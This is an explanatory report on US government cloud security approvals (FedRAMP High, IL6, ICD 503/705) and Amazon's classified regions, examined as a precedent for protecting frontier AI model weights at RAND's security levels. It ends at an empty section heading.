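# Classified and FedRAMP High Cloud Regions as a Precedent for High-Security AI Training

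## Security levels for model weights and the government's ladder of cloud approvals

Classified cloud regions are groups of data centres that commercial companies run for the United States government's secret work. Since 2013, four hyperscalers (very large general cloud providers), Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, have built such regions, along with others for sensitive but unclassified government work. Staff with security clearances run the classified regions, in buildings that government officials have approved and on networks with no connection to the internet. The companies' government regions now interest people who want to keep foreign states from stealing advanced AI models.

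A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less per thousand tokens to run such a model (a token is a word or part of one). The thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

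Much of this training happens in buildings that the AI developer does not run. OpenAI has rented clusters from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a newer cloud company that mainly rents out clusters of GPUs, the processors on which most AI models train. In *Security*, a presentation hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines and expects them to move the weights back into the data centre. In a rented data centre, the developer's security would then also depend on the cloud company's guards, repair technicians, network and hardware purchases. RAND wrote its recommendations for AI developers to carry out themselves, but a developer that rents its data centre can carry out only some of them.

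So it matters whether anyone can vouch for a cloud provider's security. The United States government already has a system for doing this, and the question is how far that system could go toward securing a commercial training site.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each security level, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs against attackers in the class with the same number. The staff, time and money figures for each class are rough upper limits for a single operation.

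| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million |
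| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

"Upper levels" here means SL4 and SL5. The budgets understate the difference between these two and the rest because they leave out a state's legal cover for its agents, its ability to intercept communications and, at OC5, access built up over decades. RAND estimates that the top states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. Insiders are classed as OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, although a disgruntled researcher has far less money and far more access.

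RAND also defines SL5, the highest level, more tentatively than the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of the attacker's operations, but a system at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of its attacker's operations.

RAND gives each level a benchmark, which lists the measures it considers the minimum and includes all those from earlier levels. For the physical protection of weights, SL1 requires nothing beyond a cloud provider's data centre. SL2 adds guards and restricted entry. By SL4 the list includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and four independent layers of security. SL5 requires eight layers and a completely isolated network, except where the model is serving customers. RAND did not intend the benchmarks as a certification standard, and its experts disagreed most about the levels that matter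 here. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that reaching this top level would probably take help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first-named author, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Most of the difficulty comes from having to do both, since a cluster in daily use would be much harder to defend than a locked safe full of disks. Nevo makes no exception for government sites, though he wants officials to study whether an existing one could be refitted.

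AI developers' own practice also falls short, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes an industry project to close the gap. The institute thinks AI systems will likely automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5 on the present path. The task force's draft standard of March 2026 aims for 2028 or 2029. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps RAND's 2024 definitions of the security levels and extends them from weights to research know-how.

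### The ladder of approvals

Nearly everything on the government side starts from one catalogue, Special Publication 800-53 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST SP 800-53). It lists controls, which are requirements for how an organisation runs its systems, buildings or staff. One control requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access, and to rescreen them later under conditions that the catalogue leaves blank. A baseline is a set of controls chosen for a given kind of system, with the blanks filled in. An overlay is a document that then adds, removes or alters controls for a particular use.

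FedRAMP, the General Services Administration (GSA) programme through which federal agencies review cloud services for unclassified data, has its own baselines drawn from the catalogue. GSA's *Cloud Security* explains that the choice of baseline depends on how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the government needs for the data. FedRAMP High, which the 2026 rules rename Class D, is the strictest baseline.

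The Defense Department has its own scale, the Impact Levels, and its guide for cloud providers, DoD (2025), lists four. IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs. IL5 covers both controlled unclassified information and unclassified data from national security systems. IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. The numbers skip because the department merged IL1 and IL3 into neighbouring levels years ago. The scale does not cover Top Secret work, for which intelligence agencies approve systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503).

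| Approval | Data covered | Who approves | Reachable from the internet | Who may operate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High (Class D) | Unclassified data whose loss would do severe harm | FedRAMP reviews the service; an official at each agency authorises that agency's use | Yes | Staff whom the provider has screened; no general rule on clearance or citizenship |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information; unclassified data of national security systems | The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approves the service; the customer's own official authorises its use | Only through the Defense Department's gateways | US persons with a background investigation |
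| IL6 | Classified data up to Secret | DISA, then the customer's own official | No; users connect over classified networks | US citizens with a Secret clearance |
| Top Secret under ICD 503 | Classified data up to Top Secret, including compartmented intelligence | An authorising official in the intelligence community | No | US citizens with a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented information |

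The approval levels partly overlap. ICD 503 is a procedure for approving systems, and agencies also apply it below Top Secret. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reports authorisation under both IL6 and ICD 503 for its Secret region, which serves military and intelligence customers. The biggest change comes between IL5 and IL6. Up to IL5, a provider can adapt a commercial region, with separate tenants and vetted staff, but from IL6 up it needs a different building, a different network and staff whom the government has individually cleared.

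Providers also need DISA's approval to sell cloud services for hosting unclassified national security information, however good their security is. Customers must choose an IL5 service from DISA's catalogue for this purpose, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a website that republishes the Defense Department's configuration rules.

### What IL6 consists of

IL6 is the rung that people working on SL5 have taken as their starting point, so its make-up matters. It has no list of controls of its own that someone wrote from scratch. It is a stack, and *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online tool for comparing IL6 with the proposed SL5 controls, gives the layers in order:

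1. FedRAMP High, the civilian baseline for unclassified data.
2. CNSSI 1253, an instruction from the Committee on National Security Systems on choosing controls for national security systems. FedRAMP takes the highest of a system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability and applies it across the board. CNSSI 1253 keeps the three ratings apart and picks controls for each.
3. The Classified Information Overlay, which adjusts the selection for systems that hold classified data.
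4. FedRAMP+, the Defense Department's additions.

Where two layers conflict, the later one applies, regardless of which is stricter. For example, if FedRAMP High required a provider to rescreen staff every five years and the Classified Information Overlay required it every year, the yearly rule would apply because the overlay comes later in the order.

That order of precedence comes from the catalogue, which is not a Defense Department publication, but other sources confirm the components. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes a FedRAMP High authorisation plus the FedRAMP+ controls and a classified overlay. Most of the additions for IL5 also apply at IL6. Microsoft adds that a provider must meet further requirements before DISA will grant the approval. One of them concerns the site. A rule reproduced in STIG Viewer (2025) requires Secret data to stay on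 dedicated cloud infrastructure, in facilities approved to process classified information at that level or higher. The building is approved through a separate process under its own directive, ICD 705.

Much of IL6 is therefore public and civilian in origin. Any company can read SP 800-53 and the FedRAMP High baseline and build to them. This is partly why *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's draft, is an overlay on SP 800-53. High-security organisations already work with that catalogue, and an overlay needs to state only what differs from it. Thiergart and colleagues plan to add a detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5 in later versions.

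### Baseline, assessment and authorisation

People use "FedRAMP High" and "IL6" loosely to mean a list of controls, an inspection against that list, or an official's decision. A buyer of secure computing needs to know which of these a provider has.

A baseline is only a list of security controls. A company can adopt it without an outside assessment, and a claim that a service "aligns with" FedRAMP High may mean only that the company has done so.

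An assessment covers a particular system, within a defined boundary, over a limited period. Assessors read documents, interview staff, run scans and report which controls work. They do not examine equipment outside the boundary or anything that changes after they leave. This is why FedRAMP also requires continuous monitoring, which consists of scans, reports and reassessments after a provider's first approval.

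Authorisation is a decision by a government official, who reads the assessment and accepts the remaining risk on behalf of an agency, for a stated use. The official may well sign while known weaknesses are open, on the provider's promise to fix them by certain dates. DISA's approvals are "provisional" because they cover the service in general, and the military customer's own official still has to accept the risk of putting a particular system on it. "Accreditation" is an older word for this kind of decision that officials still use for buildings, but "authorisation" is now usual for cloud services.

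An authorisation thus means that a named person found the risk tolerable for the government's own data, and it doesn't automatically extend to anyone else's. An AI developer training its own commercial model has no agency official to accept the risk for it, but it could still adopt the baseline and pay for the assessment. That seems to be roughly what RAND's SL4 benchmark requires, since it calls for "compliance with the FedRAMP High standards" and doesn't mention an agency's signature.

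### Ranking the data and ranking the attacker

DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* defines an Impact Level by the sensitivity of the information that a service will store or process, and by how much harm would follow if the information leaked, changed or became unavailable. This definition does not mention the attacker, whereas RAND first described the attacker, including headcount and budget, and then asked what would stop the attack.

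The government's cloud approvals and RAND's security levels correspond to some extent. Governments classify information largely because foreign intelligence services want it, and the people who wrote the rules for Top Secret systems had those services in mind, so a Top Secret region should be harder to steal from than an ordinary one. RAND's benchmarks draw on the government's requirements on the same assumption. They include FedRAMP High compliance at SL4 and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information at SL5. But RAND treats each requirement as only one part of a security level. FedRAMP High compliance is one of about forty measures that RAND adds at SL4, and the Top Secret equivalent is one of seventeen that it adds at SL5.

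There is also evidence that high classification and heavy spending do not keep the strongest attackers out. RAND notes severe breaches at several American intelligence agencies. Its experts also estimated a single operation's chance of success with each method of attack. They gave an OC4 operation a 20 to 40 per cent chance of reaching into an air-gapped network, one with no connection to the internet or other less trusted networks, and an OC5 operation a 60 to 80 per cent chance. The chance of getting an agent hired by the target was 40 to 60 per cent for OC4 and more than 80 per cent for OC5.

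The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus whatever specific defence the attack method had to defeat. They counted an attack as a success if it helped towards theft, even if it fell well short of obtaining the weights. A classified region, with cleared staff and inspected buildings, should be better protected than that company, but the scores don't measure by how much. They do suggest that an air gap, probably the most striking feature of the classified regions, is a much stronger barrier to an ordinary state operation than to a top-priority one.

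The mismatch is more awkward for model weights. A company's weights are commercial property, and however dangerous the model, they count as unclassified unless the government classifies them. Read literally, the ladder puts them at FedRAMP High, the rung for unclassified data whose loss would do severe harm. But FedRAMP High services are reachable from the internet, and the programme has no general requirement that operators hold clearances. The attacker who most wants the weights may be the one with 1,000 people and $1 billion. A developer aiming for SL5 would therefore have to ask for the protections of a higher rung, where its data does not formally belong.

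Someone would have to attack an approved site with a state's resources to learn how one scale translates to the other. FedRAMP's assessors do run penetration tests, but Nevo argues that commercial testers cannot reproduce what state agencies do. He proposes quarterly exercises against important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA, using physical intrusion, insider credentials and software flaws unknown to the vendor. If anyone has run such exercises against the classified cloud regions, the results are presumably classified. Outsiders have to rely on the public record of how the companies built and staffed their regions, what the approvals required, and where the security failed.

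## Amazon's Secret and Top Secret regions, 2013 to 2026

Amazon built the first classified cloud region. Outsiders know more about its origins than about those of any later region because IBM lost the contract and contested the award. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints about federal contracts, and then a federal court reviewed the CIA's procurement papers and published their findings.

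### What the CIA ordered

In June 2012 the CIA invited bids for Commercial Cloud Services, or C2S, a contract to supply cloud computing to the whole intelligence community. Under the terms described in GAO's *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the winner would install a copy of its existing public cloud on government premises, changing it where necessary, and then run the servers, storage and networks. The agencies would supply their own data and applications. The contract allowed 270 days to get a first version working.

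This was a departure for Amazon, which normally sold computing over the internet. Its executives had argued that private clouds were not real clouds, according to *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013). The CIA wanted a version of Amazon's public cloud that the public could not access, with the tools and scale that came from serving commercial customers. Wheeler (2013) called it a "custom clone" in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*, the court opinion that settled the dispute.

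The CIA chose Amazon in February 2013. Agencies could order up to $600 million during the base period, which Nextgov's *Inside the IBM/Amazon protest* (2013) reported as a deal worth $600 million over four years. The press has used that figure ever since. The CIA compared the bids using the total for the start-up work and six sample workloads, which came to $148 million for Amazon and $94 million for IBM. None of these figures measures what the agencies eventually spent.

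The CIA accepted Amazon's higher price mainly for technical reasons. It wanted a cloud that would automatically add computers as an application got busier, and IBM's final proposal did not make clear whether its public cloud could do this for software that customers wrote themselves. The CIA graded security pass or fail, and both companies passed, so Amazon's win is not evidence that its design was harder to attack.

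IBM's protest succeeded at GAO on two grounds. The first was the way the CIA compared prices for a sample data-analysis job. IBM had priced a single run of about 36 hours, and the CIA multiplied this by 243 to fill a year. GAO objected that nobody knew how many runs Amazon's price covered, so the two prices might not be for the same amount of work. The second was a change the CIA made after choosing Amazon. It had required the provider to certify that all the software it supplied would be kept free of viruses, but it then agreed to limit this promise to software that Amazon had developed itself. The promise therefore no longer covered the outside products in Amazon's proposal, which included the MySQL database and Red Hat's version of Linux.

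Amazon sued to stop the CIA from reopening the competition. Nextgov's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013) reported that Judge Thomas Wheeler ruled in Amazon's favour on 7 October 2013, a few hours after hearing the arguments. He held that IBM never had a chance of winning and appeared to have manufactured the pricing dispute.

The virus clause matters more for AI training than the price does. The CIA's contracting officer testified that he would have objected to the change if he had paid more attention to it. The agency argued that the system still had to pass assessment under the intelligence community's ICD 503, which covers malicious code, and Wheeler agreed that the clause was redundant. He may well be right, but Amazon still did not vouch for other people's code, and the agencies relied on the assessment to catch problems. A training cluster also runs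 a lot of code that neither the cloud company nor the AI developer wrote, including GPU drivers and open-source libraries.

### Who took the financial risk

Amazon had the CIA as a customer before it installed anything. The CIA supplied the premises, and each bidder named a guaranteed minimum payment for the first year of service. Amazon asked for $25 million and IBM for $39 million. According to GAO, this payment would let the provider recover part of its initial infrastructure spending. Beyond the minimum, Amazon's income depended on how much the agencies bought at fixed catalogue prices. The contract could run for ten years if the CIA took up both its options.

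Amazon bore some risk, but it had a large customer that had few alternatives and might stay for a decade. A company that built a high-security training site would probably want something similar from an AI developer or the government, since few other tenants would pay extra for the isolation.

### The regions Amazon built

Amazon opened the Top Secret region, now called Top Secret-East, in 2014. Amazon describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud that the government accredited for classified work. The Secret region followed in 2017. Intelligence agencies could order it through C2S, but other agencies needed their own contracts and access to a Secret-level network. Amazon announced the Secret region before the approval process finished, writing that it "will be assessed and accredited" under ICD 503.

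Top Secret-West opened in 2021, more than 1,000 miles from the first Top Secret region. AWS says each region has several "availability zones", which are groups of data centres in separate buildings with their own power and network connections. An agency can copy its data to another zone or to the other region, so it can keep working if a site fails. AWS added a second Secret region, Secret-West, in October 2025. In AWS's announcement of the plan, the Army's chief information officer said the Army would use Secret-West as a backup site.

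Until 2026, defence contractors generally had to build their own computer rooms for their own classified work. On 30 June of that year, Amazon opened Secret-East to these companies, starting with Northrop Grumman. The service has DISA's provisional approval at IL6, and contractors connect to it over private lines from their existing secure facilities. Amazon says setting up a new classified environment now takes days, whereas buying hardware and fitting out a facility typically took months.

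This is the closest case to an AI company renting a classified region, but the match is not close. Customers must belong to the National Industrial Security Program, through which the government supervises companies that hold classified information, and the service is for classified work. A developer training an ordinary commercial model would seem to have no eligible work to run there.

Amazon's existing government customers have also moved more slowly than it would like. In June 2026 it offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits, available until October 2030, for moving work to its cloud. Amazon says many of their workloads have still not moved because of the cost of migration. A secure site can therefore take more than a decade to fill even with a committed customer, though an AI developer short of GPUs would presumably fill one faster.

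### What an air-gapped region needs of its own

Engineers elsewhere in the company can monitor, update and repair an ordinary cloud region remotely. The provider has to do all of this from inside an air-gapped region, so it must build a second, smaller version of much of its own operation there.

Amazon has published only an outline of these regions. AWS claims "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, along with 24-hour support from cleared US citizens. Amazon's *Security on a global scale*, a recruitment page, describes a team called Amazon Dedicated Cloud that develops and deploys tools on air-gapped networks. The Secret region also has its own catalogue of third-party software, which AWS says opened with 170 products from 30 vendors. The rest of this description is inferred from what any cloud has to do.

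Suppose an intelligence analyst wants 100 servers for an afternoon. She first has to sign in, and an identity system has to check who she is and what she may use. That system has to be inside the region, with its own accounts and passwords, because the region cannot query the one that serves Amazon's commercial customers.

Her request then goes to the control software, which finds free machines, starts them, connects them to storage and records who is using what. This software is most of what distinguishes a cloud from a warehouse of computers. The region needs a complete copy of it, the databases it depends on, and basic services such as clocks and the directory that turns names into network addresses. Any part that relies on a server outside the region will fail, so engineers have to find and rewrite every such dependency.

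The servers encrypt what they store, and the keys have to stay in the classified region with them. If Amazon kept the keys in a commercial region, the servers couldn't fetch them, and someone who stole the encrypted disks would have a second place to look for the keys.

Monitoring software collects temperatures, error counts and records of who did what. In the classified regions, cleared staff must read this data at consoles in an approved room, whereas on the public cloud it could go to any Amazon office. Staff also need spare parts nearby, because every replacement must pass whatever inspection the site requires. They can't simply send a failed disk back to its manufacturer for analysis, since it may still hold classified data.

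An air-gapped region still has network connections. AWS offers customers of its Secret and Top Secret clouds dedicated lines from their own networks. An attacker who has taken over a computer on one of those networks is already inside the air gap, but must still get past the identity system and other controls. Opening the Secret cloud to contractors increased the number of buildings connected to it, though Amazon says contractors' work runs in a physically separate environment.

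### How software gets in and data gets out

The region also needs a way to receive new software, because an unpatched cloud would become easier to attack over time. Amazon's fullest public account of this transfer is a 2021 white paper (latest edition AWS 2024) on "cross-domain solutions", which are controlled links between networks of different sensitivity. Amazon has since added a warning, reproduced in AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), that the white paper is for historical reference and may be out of date.

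The simpler kind of link carries data in only one direction. A common design is a single strand of optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. Because the receiving side has no transmitter, no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow. The other kind, a guard, passes data in both directions. It is typically a hardened server with a separate network card for each side, and it checks all data against a set of rules and blocks anything suspect or unfamiliar.

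Amazon runs its own transfer service, AWS Diode, which can carry compiled programs as well as documents. A software patch probably reaches a classified region roughly as follows:

1. Amazon's engineers write the patch and test it on an unclassified copy of the system. This step is inference.
2. They place the package in cloud storage on the unclassified side, where Diode picks it up. Amazon has documented this use of storage.
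3. Diode passes it to the classified side. Amazon describes virus scanning and deep inspection of content as features of such links in general, without giving Diode's exact rules.
4. Cleared staff inside verify where the package came from, try it on a few machines and then install it more widely. This is also inference.

Other organisations got such a route later. DISA (2025) announced that its software developers could now use a cross-domain link, after years of burning CDs by hand and carrying them across. According to ExecutiveGov's *DISA boosts DevSecOps support through software integration*, the link was Amazon's and connects IL5 systems with IL6 ones.

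Scanning files as they enter the region can detect known malicious code and reject malformed files. It is much less likely to detect a deliberate weakness in a valid update, especially one from the provider's own engineers. The air gap would make it harder for an attacker to send commands to malicious code inside the region or receive data from it, but the code could still destroy or quietly alter a model without any outside connection.

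Amazon has published less about how data leaves its classified regions than about how it enters. As of December 2020, Diode controlled data flowing into Amazon's classified regions. Data leaving them would presumably need a guard or a separate one-way link, and someone with the authority to approve its release. This is manageable for a report that an official can read. But a file of model weights contains billions of numbers with no visible meaning, and neither an official nor a guard could tell by looking whether someone had hidden other data in it.

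A narrow, supervised exit is the main attraction for a developer worried about theft. But AWS does not let customers put their own equipment in its data centres, so a developer that wanted the rate-limiting hardware from RAND's SL4 benchmark at the exit would have to persuade Amazon to install it or keep it at the developer's own site. AWS also warns that cross-domain systems are expensive to own and that even changing a link's message rules can affect its approval. That would be difficult for AI developers because they change their software constantly.

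The same barriers slow repairs. If the control software in a classified region starts to fail, the engineer who wrote it cannot log in from outside to watch the fault as it happens or undo the last update. A cleared colleague has to describe the symptoms, perhaps in general terms, since the error records may contain classified data. The engineer then tries to reproduce the fault on an unclassified copy and sends a fix through the inspected route. This whole account of repairs is inference, and Amazon has not published how long the process takes or how often it happens. Amazon can avoid some of the delay by having cleared engineers who know the code well, but they are scarce.

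Outside suppliers have the same difficulty. AWS tells software vendors that classified work often requires cleared staff, approved facilities and a long authorisation process. In a training cluster, the suppliers of GPUs, network switches and cooling equipment would have to find cleared staff or give the operator enough knowledge to manage without them. Faults are routine in clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, and one fault can halt a run across all of them, so repair delays would be more disruptive there than in a cloud whose customers mostly use separate machines.

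### The $50 billion plan and the scale of frontier training

Amazon said almost nothing about the size of its classified regions for most of this period. In November 2025 it announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for government customers, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts (GW) of capacity to its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions. GovCloud, launched in 2011, is Amazon's separate cloud for sensitive but unclassified work. Amazon planned to break ground in 2026 and said agencies would be able to train and customise models in these regions as well as run them.

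In the announcement, Amazon presented the plan as its own investment, whereas in 2013 the contract came first. It did not name a customer whose contract would pay for the plan, although it already held several large government contracts. The announced figures work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt. This doesn't show how much secrecy adds to the price, because the plan includes both classified and unclassified capacity and the $50 billion is an upper limit.

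Progress since then is hard to judge from public sources. On 30 June 2026, Dave Levy, who runs Amazon's public-sector business, still called 1.3 GW "the goal", according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). Amazon mentioned the expansion again in its summary of that week's announcements but named no site and reported no construction.

The planned total is large even by the standards of frontier AI. In September 2026, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, from the research group Epoch AI, put Colossus 2 first among operating sites at about 946 megawatts (MW). Amazon plans nearly 1.4 times that, but will spread it over regions in different parts of the country. An equal split among the two GovCloud, two Secret and two Top Secret regions would give each about 220 MW, less than a quarter of Colossus 2. Amazon hasn't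 published the actual split, which could be very uneven.

A classified Amazon region with plenty of power in total might still have no single building in which a frontier model could train, because Amazon keeps the region's availability zones apart so that one accident cannot stop them all. A large training run works best with its GPUs close together on one very fast network, because they exchange results continually. Developers can split a run across sites, but they then have to send large volumes of sensitive data between them.

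Amazon has published one figure explicitly for classified work. On 26 August 2026, it and the chipmaker NVIDIA announced plans for government "AI factories" with 100,000 GPUs, for work at IL6 and above. Amazon did not say where the factories would be, when they would start operating, how much power they would use or whether they count towards the 1.3 GW. In the same announcement, the companies promised 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs across all of Amazon's regions in 2027 and 2028. ExecutiveBiz's *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* describes the government GPUs as part of that expansion, which would make them 5 per cent of it.

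A recent NVIDIA GPU needs roughly 2 to 3 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so 100,000 would draw roughly 200 to 300 MW, a fifth to a third of the power of Colossus 2. If Amazon put them all in one place, they would form a large training cluster, though well short of the largest. It would also show that a company can run modern GPUs in large numbers under classified rules, which no public evidence yet establishes. But the machines would be for government work, so a commercial developer would need a new arrangement to train there or a new site built on the same pattern.

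### Google's and Oracle's designs

Amazon no longer has this market to itself. In 2020 the CIA replaced C2S with a larger contract, C2E, which it awarded to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Oracle's design is fairly close to Amazon's, with separate disconnected regions for Secret and Top Secret work, but Oracle also sells an isolated region that a customer can install on its own premises. For unclassified government work, Google mostly adds controls to its ordinary American regions. For classified work, it packages a version of its cloud as racks of equipment that never need to contact Google. The customer can put the racks in a building of its choice and have Google, a contractor or its own staff operate them. The customer can therefore start small and keep control of the site, which might suit an AI developer that wants to run a finished model under guard. This design is less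 obviously suited to training a frontier model, which needs thousands of racks working together, and the customer must find a building that the government will approve.

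## Accrediting the building: ICD 705 applied to a data hall

An intelligence agency must first accredit the building that houses a Top Secret cloud region, regardless of who runs the equipment. Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), sets the rules for sensitive compartmented information (SCI), which is intelligence that only people briefed on a particular source or programme may see. Agencies and contractors may store, process or discuss SCI only in a SCIF, a room or building that an official has accredited for it. A site that holds only ordinary Secret data also needs government approval, but it does not have to be a SCIF.

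The directive is only a few pages long. The details are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). The 2021 edition added a chapter on officers from allied countries. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that for SCI, so the specification is the closest thing to a building code for SL5.

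### The company's clearance and its sponsor

A company needs a facility clearance before it can run a SCIF. The clearance is the government's finding that the company is eligible for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles the process for most contractors, and its review covers foreign ownership, among other things.

Federal regulations, quoted in *Jobs That Sponsor a Security Clearance*, bar a contractor from applying for its own clearance. Under DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request*, the request must come from a government contracting office or from a contractor that already has a clearance. DCSA then checks that the company needs classified information for work on a classified contract. The main evidence is the DD 254, a form that sets out a contract's security requirements. A company can find a sponsor while bidding, but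 DCSA (2019) warned that it would reject the request unless the company needed classified information during the bid.

Sponsors and companies often get the paperwork wrong. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and FCL Package Submission Procedures* (2023) put the rejection rate at 53 per cent for sponsorship packages and 70 per cent for new or upgraded clearances. The queue has since shortened to 247 pending cases in fiscal year 2025, down from as many as 482, according to DCSA budget figures cited in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article on a job board for cleared workers.

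The SCIF needs a sponsor too. *An overview of what's required*, a guide from Adamo Security, a company in the SCIF business, tells readers to find a government sponsor who can justify their need for access and advise on the design. NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, applies the same principle to the Navy's own units: "No Concept Approval = no requirement = no SCIF."

An AI developer with an ordinary commercial model has no classified contract to show DCSA. A cloud company could qualify through other classified work and ask its sponsor to accept a hall also used for commercial training. The sponsor might well refuse. Even if it agreed, the developer's engineers would need clearances or an escort at all times.

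A developer could instead follow the specification without seeking accreditation, and the draft SL5 standard includes a private version of ICD 705. But officials adjust a SCIF's protections using classified threat assessments, which a private builder would not have.

### From plan to accreditation

The head of each intelligence agency can accredit SCIFs or delegate that power to one named accrediting official. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which covers matters such as who may enter the site, how guards will search them and how the company will protect the drawings. The accrediting official must approve the plan before the company awards the construction contract, and must approve the final design before construction starts.

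During construction, the site security manager inspects the work and reports any violation within three business days. The company then completes a 21-page checklist on the finished building and tests its alarms and soundproofing. The accrediting official or a deputy inspects the site before granting accreditation.

After that, the SCIF's own security officer inspects it every year, and the accrediting official's inspectors return at least every five years, or sooner if the threat or the building changes. An operator might replace most of a GPU hall's hardware between two of the inspectors' visits, although the security officer must immediately report any change that affects security.

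If conditions become unsatisfactory, the accrediting official can suspend the accreditation. The occupants must then close the SCIF and move their SCI to another SCIF. An office with a few safes and computers can do this, but a training run that fills a large hall would probably have to stop.

The accrediting official may approve an unusual design that protects at least as well as the standard one. A weaker design needs a waiver from the agency head or another named official, based on a documented mission need. An official who wants to exceed the standard also needs a waiver. The directive aims to let agencies use one another's SCIFs, which is easier if they all have the same requirements. A company can presumably add protections voluntarily, but an official could not, without a waiver, require the eight independent layers in RAND's SL5 benchmark as a condition of accreditation.

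### What the specification requires

These are the main rules for a SCIF inside the United States.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling | A continuous perimeter, with walls sealed and finished from the structural floor to the structural ceiling |
| Doors | One main entrance with a government-approved combination lock; alarms on emergency exits at all hours |
| Entry | Recognition by a briefed person, or two out of badge, PIN and biometric check |
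| Ducts | Bars or grilles across openings larger than 96 square inches (about 620 square centimetres), with an exception for narrow slots |
| Pipes and other metal | Grounding or non-conducting sections where a specialist recommends them |
| Telecommunications cables | One shared opening where possible; a record of each cable's use; removal or safe termination of unused lines |
| Alarms | Sensors on perimeter doors, motion detectors, 24 hours of backup power and tests twice a year |
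| Guards' response | Within 15 minutes for closed storage; within 5 for open storage, or 15 with "security in depth" |
| Sound | Loud speech inside must be unintelligible outside |

Closed storage requires staff to lock classified material in safes when it is not in use, while open storage lets them leave it out. A GPU cluster cannot be locked in a safe, so a data hall would need either approval for open storage or cleared staff present around the clock. "Security in depth" means outer protection that makes guards more likely to detect an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF. A fenced compound with a controlled gate can qualify. Most large data centres already have one, so their guards might be allowed the longer response time.

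The walls may not be very strong. The standard design is three layers of plasterboard on studs, with sound-absorbing material in between. Open storage without security in depth requires added steel mesh or plywood. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, in its chapters on overseas SCIFs, treats these stronger walls as giving five minutes of protection against forced entry.

The wall delays an intruder until the guards arrive. This is reasonable protection against a burglar, and a spy would find it hard to cut through the wall without leaving traces. But it would not stop an agent who had got a job at the site and could enter with a valid badge.

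The soundproofing, too, is meant only to keep people outside from overhearing a conversation by accident. The Center states that it is not meant to defeat deliberate technical interception.

TEMPEST deals with data leaking through stray signals from equipment. Computers give off radio signals and can put faint electrical signals on metal that leaves the building, including power cables and water pipes. A spy with a sensitive receiver may be able to reconstruct some of the data from these signals. A government specialist, the certified TEMPEST technical authority, reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures such as foil in the walls, filters on power lines and non-conducting sections in pipes.

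For this review, the company must supply the distance from the SCIF to the edge of the land it controls and identify foreign-controlled premises within 100 metres. It must also map every pipe, duct and metal cable that leaves the SCIF. Fibre-optic lines need much less attention because glass does not conduct electricity. According to Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle*, the DD 254 has only a yes-or-no box for TEMPEST, so a builder may not know what the measures will cost until the specialist has seen the plans.

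Construction workers in the United States generally do not need clearances. The Center recommends using American companies that employ American citizens. It also permits permanent residents, and it permits foreign workers if the accrediting official arranges extra precautions. The official can also assign construction surveillance technicians, who know the building trades and how spies hide listening devices, to watch the work. Once the SCIF is in use, cleared staff must escort uncleared visitors and watch them at all times.

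### A 100 MW hall as an illustration

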